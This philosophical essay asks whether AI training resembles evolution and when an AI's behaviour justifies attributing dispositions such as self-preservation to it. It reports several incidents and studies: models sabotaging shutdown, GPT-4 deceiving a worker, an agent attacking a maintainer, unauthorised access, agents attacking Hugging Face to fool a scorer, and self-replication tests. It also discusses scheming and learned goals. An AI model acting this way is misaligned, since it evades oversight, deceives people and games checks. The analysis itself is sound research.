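The human genome has about 3 billion letters. There are four possible letters, so each carries 2 bits of information, and the genome can hold at most about 6 billion bits. A human brain has around 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections in all. To say which neuron a connection leads to takes

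log₂(10¹¹) ≈ 37 bits

so a full list would need about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, some 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Genes must therefore supply compact rules, such as which types of cell connect to which, and development and experience do the rest. Zador argues that these rules still account for most of what animals do. A spider can hunt soon after it hatches, before it has had time to learn much.

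A model with 70 billion 16-bit parameters takes up about 1.1 trillion bits, nearly 190 times the capacity of the human genome, and a copy of the model includes all of those bits.

The bottleneck also restricts which faults evolution can pass on. A fairly simple rule for building a nervous system can produce a taste for sugar or a readiness to see snakes in the grass, but not the belief that Toronto is the capital of Canada. Training can produce both kinds of fault in a network because it can reach any setting of the parameters. A model's very specific false beliefs are therefore a kind of fault that people also have but are not born with.

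Zador distinguishes evolution across generations from learning within a lifetime, which starts from what evolution produced. The closest thing a language model has to a genome is probably the short program that defines the network and its training procedure, which Turing also compared to hereditary material. That program is tiny compared with the trained model and contains none of the knowledge the model gains in training, such as facts about Canada.

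### Is gradient descent itself a kind of selection?

Some writers accept most of these differences but still think gradient descent is a broader kind of selection. In Arthur's account, the most careful of these, a system undergoes cumulative selection if its features vary randomly, some of its states last longer than others, and each state lasts about as long as the ones just before it. These conditions don't require reproduction or a population.

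The lock with 23 wheels is an example of selection without a population, since there is only one lock and it never has offspring. If all the wheels spun every second until the whole phrase appeared by luck, finding it would take about 10²⁵ years. If correct letters stay fixed, even the slowest version takes about ten minutes. This is a good argument that selection is powerful because it keeps partial successes, not because it acts on a population.

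Arthur then applies the definition to stochastic gradient descent. The random choice of training data makes the parameters vary. A network changes more slowly as it nears the best settings, because the slopes are less steep there, so states close to those settings last longer. Each state is similar to the last because the step size is small.

Gradient descent calculates one change and makes it, rather than producing a range of candidates and keeping the good ones. If the change turns out badly, the next update starts from there. Arthur objects that the variation isn't random, because the gradient steers it. The reply is that breeders steer too, and that including biased searches in the definition does little harm. But breeders steer only by choosing which animals mate. A breeder who wants woollier sheep still has to wait to see what the lambs are like, because mutation in the lambs is as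 random as it is in the wild.

Persistence is also a problematic measure of success. Slopes are gentle near the best settings, but they can also be gentle near bad ones. A network stuck on a plateau where it does everything badly would persist for a long time, and by this definition the settings that kept it there would be adaptations.

*Induction, Popper, and machine learning* bases a different argument on the lottery ticket hypothesis. A network starts with random parameters and contains an enormous number of smaller networks, each made up of some of its connections. According to the hypothesis, much of what training does is find a small network that happened to start with good parameters. That sounds much more like selection, since there are many candidates and most are passed over.

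Finding a lucky subnetwork only filters what was there at the start, though, like pouring gravel through a series of finer and finer sieves. Only the smallest stones reach the bottom, and no new sizes appear on the way down. This isn't cumulative selection under Arthur's own distinctions. Gradient descent also improves the parameters of whatever it finds, but it does so by calculation rather than selection.

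The part of a language model's training most like natural selection may be the reinforcement learning that comes later, when the model tries out different answers to the same request. The answers that score well become more common. But these variants are all answers from one model, whose parameters still change by gradient descent. The model is more like a comedian who tries out jokes and keeps the ones that get a laugh than like an evolving population.

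### Evolution, learning or culture?

In *Direct Fit to Nature* (2020), Uri Hasson, Samuel Nastase and Ariel Goldstein make the best-known case that training and evolution are alike. They argue that evolution fits organisms to the world without any understanding of the problem, and that training does something similar when it adjusts a large network's millions of parameters to fit millions of examples. Such a network doesn't need to discover simple rules. For example, if it has been trained on faces from enough angles, it can recognise one at an angle in between. They suggest that brains learn in much the same way.

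The comparison is fair if "blind" means "without foresight", since a gradient does supply a direction. From it we can usefully predict that anything fitted closely to a sample of the world is liable to go wrong outside it. Newly hatched sea turtles, for example, head for the brightest horizon, which used to be the sea, but street lights now lead them inland. The models that answered "switch" in the version of the Monty Hall puzzle with the golden sheep made a similar mistake. The similarity is in how faults arise, but which faults arise depends on the sample, which for a language model is text.

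Zador's figures are a problem for the comparison between training and natural selection. Hasson and his colleagues describe systems with a great many adjustable parameters, but the genome is tiny compared with the brain it builds. Evolution can't store a close fit to millions of separate cases in the genome's 6 billion bits. If anything in nature fits the world the way a large network does, it is evolution and learning combined.

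Training may be more like learning within a lifetime than like natural selection. It changes one individual, using feedback about particular mistakes, and doesn't require any deaths. Turing classed it as education for similar reasons. But a network starts with random numbers, whereas evolution has already organised a child's brain. Neuroscientists also disagree about whether the brain does anything like backpropagation.

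Networks in training also differ from human learners in how they forget, and in this respect they are more like evolving species. Erden and Faltings describe how a network that learns a second task usually gets much worse at the first, unless its training mixes in old examples. The new error measure doesn't penalize the network for losing the first skill. Someone who learns Spanish doesn't normally forget how to ride a bicycle. But species do lose abilities this way, and Arthur mentions fish that lost their sight after moving into caves.

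A trained model can pick up a new task from examples in a prompt, and one could also argue that this is the real counterpart of human learning, while training corresponds to evolution. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, objects that this process doesn't change the model's parameters, so it isn't learning if learning means a lasting change. A model taught a card game in a conversation on Monday needs the rules again on Tuesday if it has no record of that conversation, whereas a person who learned the game would still know it.

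Cultural transmission is the third possibility. People get most of their knowledge from other people, and a language model gets nearly all of its knowledge from what people have written. This comparison explains little about how models learn, but it is the best guide to what they learn. The models' reliance on the 0.05 threshold for P-values is a clear example, since no gene encodes that threshold and few people would arrive at it on their own.

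Culture also shapes training methods. *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution* (2022) treats the research field as an evolving system whose variants are ideas, and notes that new ideas don't seem random the way mutations are. Turing gave an early description of this in his experimenter, who thinks of a likely remedy instead of waiting for a lucky accident. Ideas compete for attention and spread between laboratories, so the outer loop is arguably a real case of evolution, though it is the methods that evolve, and people copy them.

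Training shares features with several human processes but fully matches none of them. It works most like learning, because it corrects one system using that system's own mistakes. Like evolution, it starts from almost nothing and needs far more data than one person could encounter in a lifetime. It mostly transmits culture, so the human faults we should most expect in a language model are those that appear in people's writing.

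## When similar behaviour justifies attributing human-like dispositions

Language models learn from text in which many characters beg for their lives. A model might produce the same plea not to be switched off whether it is disposed to keep itself running or is only continuing the conversation as such a character would.

Many people lean towards the first reading without thinking about it. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, say that people attribute human traits to technology automatically and unconsciously, even when they are technical experts. They analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that human-like terms for language models were common and becoming more common. A strong impression that a model wants something is therefore poor evidence that it does, though the first reading could still be true.

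### Acts, roles and dispositions

A disposition is what a system would do across a range of conditions, including those not yet observed. A wine glass is fragile even if it is never dropped. A single act can mislead us about a disposition, since a cast-iron pan isn't fragile just because it cracks under a steam hammer.

Safety testers have the same problem. In 2023 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, tested whether GPT-4 could get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. GPT-4 asked a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve one, and claimed to have poor eyesight when the worker asked if it was a robot. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, explains that such tests are meant to reveal what a model would do without instructions, outside the laboratory. He also reports the computer scientist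 Melanie Mitchell's objection that the testers had to prompt GPT-4 vigorously and guide it along the way. GPT-4 did produce a false statement, but if it needed that much help, we can't infer much from the episode about whether it would deceive anyone unaided.

Even regular behaviour may reflect a role rather than a human-like disposition. An actor who plays Macbeth talks about murder every night but stops when the play changes, because the actor is disposed to say whatever the part requires. Similarly, a model that makes threats whenever a prompt casts it as a villain is disposed to play villains on request. That could be dangerous, but it isn't a reason to expect threats when the model is doing an ordinary task, such as booking a train ticket.

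### Three arguments for attribution

In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill argued by analogy that other people have feelings. Applied to self-preservation, the argument goes:

1. When I want to stay alive, I avoid danger and plead with anyone who threatens me.
2. This other being behaves in the same way.
3. It is like me in whatever connects the want to the behaviour.
4. So it probably wants to stay alive too.

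When we compare people with each other, premise 3 has a lot of support that doesn't depend on what they say. They share ancestors, nervous systems and hormones, and babies recoil from pain before they can talk. A language model has no such ancestry or body. It resembles people mainly in its output, which it learned to produce from their writing. That resemblance therefore adds very little support, just as a witness's account adds very little if the witness has already read someone else's statement.

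Shared text supports premise 3 for some dispositions, such as reliance on the 0.05 threshold, which scientists also pick up from reading. The analogy is much weaker for fear of death, which doesn't originally come from reading.

A second argument drops the comparison with oneself and asks what best explains the behaviour:

1. The system has behaved in a certain way in several settings.
2. We would expect that behaviour if it had a certain disposition.
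3. No rival explanation accounts for the behaviour as well.
4. So the system probably has the disposition.

This argument can work for a machine whose internal workings are nothing like a person's. Most disputes about it concern premise 3, because there are usually several rival explanations for the behaviour, including imitation, ambiguous instructions and a goal that nobody had considered.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that less was needed. In his view, a reliable pattern in behaviour is enough:

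1. To want something is to be a system whose behaviour we can reliably predict, in many situations, by assuming that it wants that thing and acts sensibly to get it.
2. We can predict this system in that way.
3. So it wants that thing.

People playing against a chess program assume that it wants to win and ask what a good player would do, without looking at its code. Dennett didn't think that everything we can describe this way has beliefs. Assuming that a lectern wants to stay where it is, for example, adds nothing, because we already knew that it wouldn't move.

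Anyone who thinks that Block's lookup-table machine has no beliefs will reject Dennett's first premise. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives another reason to examine a system's internal workings. It distinguishes the objective a system was optimised for from any objective the system itself optimises for. A designer searched for a bottle cap shape that would keep water in, but the cap doesn't search for ways to do so. The paper counts a system as an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans and scores them against an explicitly represented objective.

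The difference also affects prediction. Two systems that have behaved alike in every situation so far can diverge in a new one because they were pursuing different goals. Dennett could accept this, since he wanted reliable predictions, but it makes his second premise harder to establish, because a pattern in ordinary conversations may not continue when a model has a bank account or a week to work alone.

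### Role play

The best-known alternative to attributing human-like dispositions to a model is to say that it is playing a character. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) explain that a chatbot's developers begin the conversation with a hidden passage that describes a helpful assistant and gives some sample dialogue. The model then continues the text as someone who fits that description probably would. The user's messages add to the description and can change it, so a user can lead the model to play a very different character, sometimes without meaning to.

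Shanahan and colleagues use the game of twenty questions to show that a chatbot may play a human role without the underlying commitments a person would have. A person thinks of an object and sticks to it. A chatbot that has agreed to do this may simply give answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. If the user gives up, asks for the object, and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits all the answers equally well. They think the same applies to the characters a chatbot plays. The model keeps a range of possible characters in play, and each exchange narrows the range.

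Science fiction contains many machines that attack people to protect themselves, so a model with a suitable prompt will play one. Shanahan and colleagues conclude that threats made in such a role don't expose an agenda in the underlying model, because it is "role-play all the way down". They explain outdated answers similarly. A model whose training ended before the 2022 World Cup final might say that France are the champions, just as a person with an out-of-date belief would, but they think the model says it because its character would say this from the standpoint of 2018.

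Their account is about base models, which have not been fine-tuned, but developers fine-tune commercial models to play one character in nearly every conversation. They also note that an agent could commit to an object in twenty questions by recording it in a hidden monologue. Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, so they can record a plan there as well as an object.

Shanahan and colleagues also concede that the distinction between playing an agent that acts for itself and being one starts to seem "a little moot" when the model can send emails or use other tools. The email is sent whether or not the model is playing a role. And if a model played the same self-protective character in every setting, even when nothing in the prompt suggested it, then by Dennett's standard it would have that disposition. So the role-play account allows dispositions to be attributed to a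 model, but only with evidence from settings that don't supply the role.

### A rule against over-attribution

Some critics want a stricter safeguard. Rushing reads the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, as well as Gary Marcus, as holding that behaviour is evidence of a general cognitive ability in an AI system only if there is a theoretical reason to think it relevant. For Bender and Koller, that reason would be that the system's words are connected to things in the world, and for Marcus, that the system has the right kind of symbolic representations.

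Rushing tests the rule by writing it in terms of probability. Let H be the hypothesis that a system has the ability, E the evidence that it passes a test, and A the claim that it has the theoretical feature. The first part of the rule says that passing makes no difference by itself:

P(H | E) = P(H)

The rest says when behaviour does count. If the feature is present, passing makes the ability more likely. If it is absent, failing makes the ability less likely. And a system that passes is more likely to have the ability if it also has the feature. These invented probabilities of having the ability meet those conditions:

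| | Passes the test | Fails the test |
|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Lacks the feature | 0.3 | 0.1 |

For passing to make no difference overall, both columns must have the same average. Both figures on the left are higher than their neighbours on the right, so the averages can match only if the feature is rarer among systems that pass. For instance, 25 per cent of those that pass might have it, and 70 per cent of those that fail:

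0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.45
0.70 × 0.6 + 0.30 × 0.1 = 0.45

Rushing proves this happens whatever the figures, so under the rule, failure counts as evidence of the feature. A dustbin's failure to answer our questions would make it more likely to have symbolic representations, which is absurd. The critics themselves think the feature helps produce the ability, which helps produce the behaviour, so they should expect the feature more often in systems that pass.

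Under a weaker rule, behaviour can count as slight evidence. Suppose that half of all systems pass and that passing adds only 0.01 to the probability of the ability. If 25 per cent of the systems that pass have the feature, then 66 per cent of those that fail must have it, which is hardly better. Rushing says that the weaker rule avoids this result only if nearly every system passes, and he finds it implausible that sophisticated behaviour is so common. But some sophisticated behaviour is that common among language models. Almost any current chatbot can write a poem, so writing one is weak evidence of anything.

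The rule also has a defence that Rushing's proof doesn't address. Courts exclude some relevant evidence because jurors tend to give it too much weight. A laboratory could likewise ignore chatty behaviour as a matter of procedure without believing it irrelevant, though it would then also ignore real warnings.

Rushing's own proposal is to list the possible causes of the behaviour and ask how probable it would be under each. Suppose we give a 10 per cent probability to a model's being disposed to protect itself, and otherwise think it imitates text. Given a prompt that reads like science fiction, a self-protective model might plead for its life with probability 0.9 and an imitator with probability 0.6. If the model does plead, the 10 per cent becomes

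(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 0.14

Now suppose that the model is doing someone's accounts, with no story in the prompt, and copies its own files elsewhere before a scheduled shutdown. If the two probabilities are 0.5 and 0.01, the same calculation gives about 0.85, so the copying is much better evidence than the moving speech.

### The opposite mistake

People can also overlook a competence that a model has. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, point out that researchers often warn against inferring competence from a model's success, but seldom against inferring incompetence from its failure. They describe two ways that people overlook competence.

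Auxiliary oversight is the assumption that a model failed because it lacked the ability, when something else about the test got in the way. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested whether models distinguish "every child has studied" from "every child have studied". Models often did worse when asked which sentence was better English than when the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences. Answering the question required judging sentences explicitly, a skill that following the grammar does not require. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar example from tests of whether a system can track someone's false belief. A base model may be unable to answer in the required format, yet assign the right continuation a higher probability than the wrong one.

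Comparisons with people can be unfair for the same reason. In one study, people beat language models at making verbs agree with distant subjects in complicated sentences. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had seen only the test items. When Andrew Lampinen gave the models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better.

The second mistake, mechanistic chauvinism, is to dismiss an ability because the system exercises it in a non-human way. If a network learns a general method of addition that no person uses, it can still add. Millière and Rathkopf consider the objection that human cognition is the only proper standard, since models learn from human data and humans are the only undisputed users of language. They reply that human abilities are a good place to start looking, but that a system shouldn't have to match humans in every detail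 to count as having an ability.

Their argument is about abilities, and being able to do something differs from being inclined to do it. Most adults can lie convincingly, though many rarely do. But people could make a similar mistake about motives. A machine disposed to avoid shutdown wouldn't need a racing heart or a fear of death. It might show the disposition only by making a backup at an odd moment, which someone watching for panic would overlook.

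This point is easy to misuse, because someone who believes AI has human-like dispositions could blame the test for every negative result. Lampinen's study suggests a fair rule, which is to identify the obstacle in the test, remove it, and see whether the behaviour appears.

### Why a machine might protect itself

A self-protective disposition in a machine could have at least three origins, and each predicts something different.

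| Origin | When the behaviour should appear | What should stop it |
|---|---|---|
| An evolved drive | In most settings, even when survival serves no other goal | Little short of changing the system |
| Usefulness for another goal | When a shutdown would get in the way of that goal | Completing the goal, or letting another system complete it |
| Imitation of human text | When the situation resembles ones in which people or characters resist | Removing the resemblance |

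The same three origins could explain the pursuit of power. People may want status for its own sake because it helped their ancestors. An AI system might seek money or access because they help with almost any task, or because it imitates ambitious characters in books.

Steven Pinker and Yann LeCun have argued that machines lack the first origin. Pinker, a psychologist, says that people who fear an AI takeover project an "alpha-male psychology" onto the concept of intelligence. He describes intelligence as the ability to find means to a goal, which doesn't supply the goal itself. LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, wrote a 2019 article with Anthony Zador, the neuroscientist behind the genomic bottleneck. They argued that natural selection produced the urge to survive and dominate, and that AI has no such history.

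This is convincing as an argument about evolved drives. But Steve Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012) had already argued that a machine wouldn't need such a drive to protect itself, because a system pursuing almost any goal will do better if it keeps running, keeps that goal and gains resources. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it has been switched off.

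The conclusion doesn't follow for every system with a task. The system has to plan, and its plans have to take account of the possibility that someone will switch it off. Resisting also has to be worth the risk. Suppose a robot has a 95 per cent chance of finishing its job if it leaves the off switch alone. Disabling the switch raises that to 99 per cent, but there is a 10 per cent chance that its owners notice and stop the job. The overall chance of success is then

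0.9 × 0.99 ≈ 0.89

so the robot does better to leave the switch alone. With careless owners, the sum could come out the other way.

LeCun replied to Russell that engineers choose a machine's objectives and can add safeguards to them. That would settle the matter if trained systems always pursued the objectives engineers chose, but according to the argument about learned goals, they may not. Pinker and LeCun's point about history also doesn't rule out imitation, since a model trained on text by evolved creatures can reproduce what they say about survival without having evolved itself.

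*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) argues that selection among AI systems could favour selfish behaviour, with or without any intention behind it. This would happen only if the systems meet the conditions for natural selection, and at most it would give them a drive to behave this way in the future.

### From human evolution to unintended goals

Hubinger and colleagues use human evolution to argue that training can produce goals that nobody chose:

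1. Evolution selected our ancestors, roughly speaking, for passing on their genes.
2. This produced people, who make plans to achieve goals of their own.
3. Those goals are different from passing on genes, as when people decide not to have children.
4. Training also selects a system for its score on some measure.
5. So training might produce a system that plans to achieve a goal other than that score.

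They call such a system a mesa-optimiser, from the Greek for "below", because its search for good plans takes place inside something that another search produced. The danger is that its goal may match the score throughout training and separate from it later. They imagine an agent that learns to find doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. Two goals would then earn the same reward:

- 1 for reaching a door, otherwise 0
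- 1 for reaching something red, otherwise 0

In a later maze with blue doors and a few red objects, the agent would go to a door if it had the first goal and to a red object if it had the second. It would navigate equally well in both cases.

Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that they don't expect the comparison with evolution to survive intense scrutiny. They offer it as an illustration and, to some extent, as proof that such a thing can happen. Carlsmith, in *Scheming AIs* (2023), also treats evolution as only a loose analogy, and thinks a process that selected among brains rather than genomes would be a closer comparison. His earlier *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) suggests that evolution gave animals substitutes for the goal of passing on genes because it would have been hard to evolve an animal with that concept, and much easier to evolve one that cares about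 injury, sex and power. A training process that starts with a cognitively sophisticated system may need substitutes less. A language model, for instance, already has plenty of text about what developers want.

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, made a more basic objection in 2023. Each person's brain starts learning from scratch, with innate rewards, in the surroundings that person grows up in. Evolution didn't train one brain on the savannah and then put it in a city. People who love ice cream ate it and found it rewarding, rather than learning to hunt for ripe fruit and then misapplying the habit. In machine learning terms, ancient and modern people are separate training runs on different data, so the difference between them isn't an example of one trained system going wrong in a new setting.

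This is a good objection to using evolution to estimate how often trained systems will acquire unintended goals. It doesn't refute the maze example, though, and something similar has happened in practice. Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on a video game in which the coin it had to reach was always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. This shows that a learned disposition can differ from the intended one, but not that the agent represented a goal and planned how to reach it.

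An unintended goal leads to the pursuit of power only through further steps. Carlsmith examines "scheming", in which a system performs well in training in order to gain power later. His main worry is that this strategy, if it works, would serve a great many different goals. His personal estimate of the probability of scheming was about 25 per cent for a system that has somewhat more than human ability, pursues goals coherently, understands its situation, and was trained by standard methods on long, varied tasks. He also gives reasons why scheming might not arise. Training might change the system's goal anyway, so scheming would fail to protect it. The extra reasoning that scheming requires might lower the system's score. And before the system understands its situation, training would penalise any goal that led it to do worse.

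### What recent tests and incidents found

Researchers can now test AI models for self-preservation. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, gave models maths problems and warned them partway through that their computer was about to shut down. Some models sabotaged the shutdown program and carried on. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then changed the instructions to say that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, and the resistance disappeared in the models they tested.

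This suggests that the models had been putting the task first when two instructions conflicted. An evolved drive would be harder to override with an instruction. Palisade later reported that some models still resisted shutdown despite clear instructions, and that resistance varied with the prompt's wording, including how strongly it suggested that the model's survival was at stake. That variation is consistent with imitation, but a system that really valued its survival would also respond to such a cue.

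Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, describes a case outside the laboratory. An AI agent submitted code to the volunteers who maintain matplotlib, a widely used charting program. When one volunteer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. In a person, this would look like spite, or at least a taste for getting one's way. But the rejection also obstructed the agent's task, and the agent's training text presumably contained many quarrels between programmers, so we can't tell from a single incident which explanation is right.

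Anthropic also looks for misconduct in controlled experiments. These searches are good at showing what a model can be led to do, but not how often it does so in ordinary use. In a June progress report, METR (2026) put little weight on such artificial demonstrations. Drawing partly on real incidents, it found that agents given hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or to appear to have completed them. This pattern spans many tasks and concerns completing them rather than surviving.

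Rates in real use are hard to work out. Anthropic has assessed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It found three by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it thought the model could have reached the internet. The scan missed some transcripts, including one that contained the fourth incident. We can't tell from four cases in so many runs whether the disposition is weak without knowing how many of those runs offered a similar opportunity.

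The most useful recent evidence from inside models concerns a different trait. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave hostile answers to unrelated questions, such as that AI should enslave humans. It didn't give such answers when the training examples made clear that the user wanted flawed code for a class. OpenAI researchers later found a direction, meaning a pattern in a network's internal numerical values, that became more active after such training. Strengthening it in an ordinary model produced bad behaviour, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced that behaviour. In ordinary text, quotations from morally dubious characters activated the direction most strongly.

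So a character from human writing had apparently become a disposition that affected behaviour on many subjects. It probably began as imitation, as Shanahan and colleagues would expect, but nobody in those conversations had asked for the character. This makes it better evidence of a trait than any number of villainous speeches produced on request.

### Stealing answers or studying the examiner?

In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking skills of thousands of AI agents. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness, but a large share of the tasks were impossible. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The obvious explanation was that they wanted to steal the answers.

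METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded instead that the attack was mainly an attempt to understand the automated scorer. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. (OpenAI's version apparently had no such check.) An answer key would therefore have been of little use to them, whereas information about the scorer might have shown them how to fool it.

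This is an inference to the best explanation, and it is stronger because it doesn't depend only on what the agents wrote. Some had set up programs to report on the scorer after their own runs ended, which makes little sense if they were looking for answers. The agents' written reasoning also supports the inference. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour tagged 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. It classed interest in the scorer as the main motive for about 60 of them, and interest in solutions or records for about 30.

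Those counts are rough. METR's investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, and didn't have time to check the tags closely. They found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

A general drive for self-preservation doesn't explain the agents' behaviour well. They repeatedly risked or ended their own runs in experiments that could help only other agents. Many thought they had already spoiled their own chances, so they had little to lose by the test's standard, but an animal with a survival instinct doesn't usually reason that way. The agents did seek passwords and control of shared computers, but mostly to beat the scorer, so usefulness for that goal explains this apparent pursuit of power well.

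The sacrifices may not have been altruism, although some agents used that word in their reasoning. An OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, and they may have read one another's messages as instructions. METR didn't investigate that, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether it belonged to a wider pattern. Many agents wrote that the attack went beyond their task, but very few held back because of it. The case supports attributing to these agents a disposition, in this kind of test, to get a passing score by forbidden means and to share what they learned. Calling them loyal or power-hungry would require evidence from other settings.

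### Tests that would support an attribution

The first test is whether the behaviour is stable across settings. If a model protects itself in a science-fiction prompt, testers can check whether it also does so in a payroll job, a translation and a game. They should vary the wording, remove hints about what they are looking for, and include settings unlike anything in training. A disposition needn't appear every time, just as a brave person sometimes runs away, but it should appear when its supposed cause is present, even if the prompt doesn't supply a script for it.

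The second is how the model responds when its incentives change. Testers could tell it that another copy will finish its work after the shutdown. If it was protecting itself for the sake of the work, it should stop resisting, while a system with something like an evolved drive should not. In a similar experiment for the Hugging Face case, testers could give new agents the same impossible tasks and credibly assure them that the scorer will give full marks for honestly reporting that a task can't be done. Agents whose only goal was to pass would then have no reason to study the scorer. If they attacked anyway, METR's explanation would look incomplete.

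Experiments like these can still mislead if the model detects the test and changes its behaviour, so the third thing to look for is a matching internal cause. Researchers would need to find a state inside the network that becomes active before self-protective acts in many settings. Weakening it should reduce those acts and leave other abilities intact, and random changes of the same size should have much less effect. The work on hostile personas comes closest to this so far. The state would also have to be active, and affect what the model does next, when a shutdown notice arrives during an ordinary task such as processing payroll. Being active when the model processes a story about a doomed robot would not be enough, because any model that reads well would have a state like that.

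## Whether AI systems could evolve, and whether as humans do

Step 7, that a system equivalent to a human mind could evolve as humans do, doesn't follow from the earlier steps. Only populations evolve, and their members don't need minds. Even a million electronic copies of one person's mind wouldn't evolve if they were identical, because selection requires differences. Step 7 could still be true, but someone would have to show that AI systems vary, pass on their traits and reproduce at different rates because of those traits.

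Very simple programs can evolve without being equivalent to human cognition. In the early 1990s the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a virtual computer full of short programs that copied themselves, with occasional errors, and competed for memory and processing time. The first program had 80 instructions. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry lists what such digital worlds produce without anyone selecting which programs survive, including parasites, parasites of parasites, deception and arms races.

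### How fast a small advantage spreads

Suppose half of a population belongs to a variant that leaves 10 per cent more copies per generation than the rest. If p is the variant's share now, its share in the next generation is

p′ = 1.1p / (1.1p + (1 − p))

which takes it from 50 per cent to 52.4. After ten generations it has 72.2 per cent, and after fifty it has 99.2. A variant that starts as one member in a million makes up half the population after about 145 generations. That is roughly 4,000 years for people, at 28 years to a generation, but less than three years for a program that reproduces once a week.

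The variant spreads only if enough of its copies keep the trait. If one in ten loses it, the variant multiplies at 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 times the rate of its rivals and slowly dies out. The formula also leaves out chance, which removes many new variants while they are still rare.

### Three kinds of AI population

| | What varies | What successors inherit | Who or what selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successive commercial models | Design, training text and fine-tuning | Methods, code and data, and sometimes parameters | Developers, customers and regulators |
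| Programs that breed and test code | Code that a language model has rewritten | The code of an earlier program | Automatic tests that people chose |
| Agents that copy themselves | Little, unless agents alter themselves or their copies | Parameters, code and the software needed to run them | Whatever lets a copy keep running |

Commercial models are the hardest case to classify. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) argue that AI systems increasingly meet the conditions for natural selection. In their description, models vary through training, compete for computing power, money and attention, and replicate when companies deploy them or train new models on their outputs. The biologist Paul Rainey (2026) says in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* that today's language models change through retraining but don't reproduce independently, which he calls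 "persistence without descent".

They disagree about what counts as offspring. A company that runs a model on 10,000 machines makes many identical copies. The model that replaces it is different, but the company built it, perhaps from scratch. The new model descends from the old one much as this year's car descends from last year's. Engineers keep what worked, and sales help decide which designs continue. Car designs therefore also loosely meet the three conditions, but nobody expects them to become ruthless.

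In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and his fellow philosopher Simon Friederich similarly describe the three conditions as a bare minimum. They follow the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who distinguishes standard cases of natural selection from marginal ones by criteria such as how faithful the copying is and whether small changes make small differences to success. According to their abstract, which appears in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents direct it more.

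AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine, both from 2025, fit the conditions better. In AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become starting points for more changes. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method.

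The Darwin Gödel Machine, by Jenny Zhang and colleagues, evolves agents that write code. It picks an agent from an archive, has a language model rewrite the agent's code, tests the result on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it works. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the problems in a test based on real software bugs, up from 20 per cent for the original. On a second test, which covered several programming languages, the score rose from 14 to 31 per cent. The gains were smaller when the researchers dropped the archive and always modified the latest agent, so keeping a population of agents seems to have helped.

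This is evolution by any reasonable definition. The code around the agents' language model changed, such as the tools for editing files, but the model itself, which is the part of the system most like a mind, stayed the same.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent setting up a working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision. The UK AI Security Institute tested the component skills in 2025 with a set of 86 tasks called RepliBench, which included renting computing power, getting a model's parameters past security and keeping a copy running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best of five models. On 15 of the 20 types of task, it had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. That is a generous standard, since a model that succeeds on only 7 per cent of attempts would meet it:

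1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52

The models had trouble with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. In December 2025 the institute reported success rates above 60 per cent for the best models on its self-replication tests, up from about 5 per cent in 2023. These tests took place in simplified, controlled settings, and passing the steps separately doesn't show that a model could complete them all in a row on the open internet.

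In *Reply to Boudry*, two biologists and an AI researcher, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), cite two experiments that went further. In one, AI systems copied themselves without an explicit prompt to do so. In the other, AI systems exploited security weaknesses to copy themselves without authorisation. The three researchers add that the systems' ability to copy themselves did not itself come from evolution.

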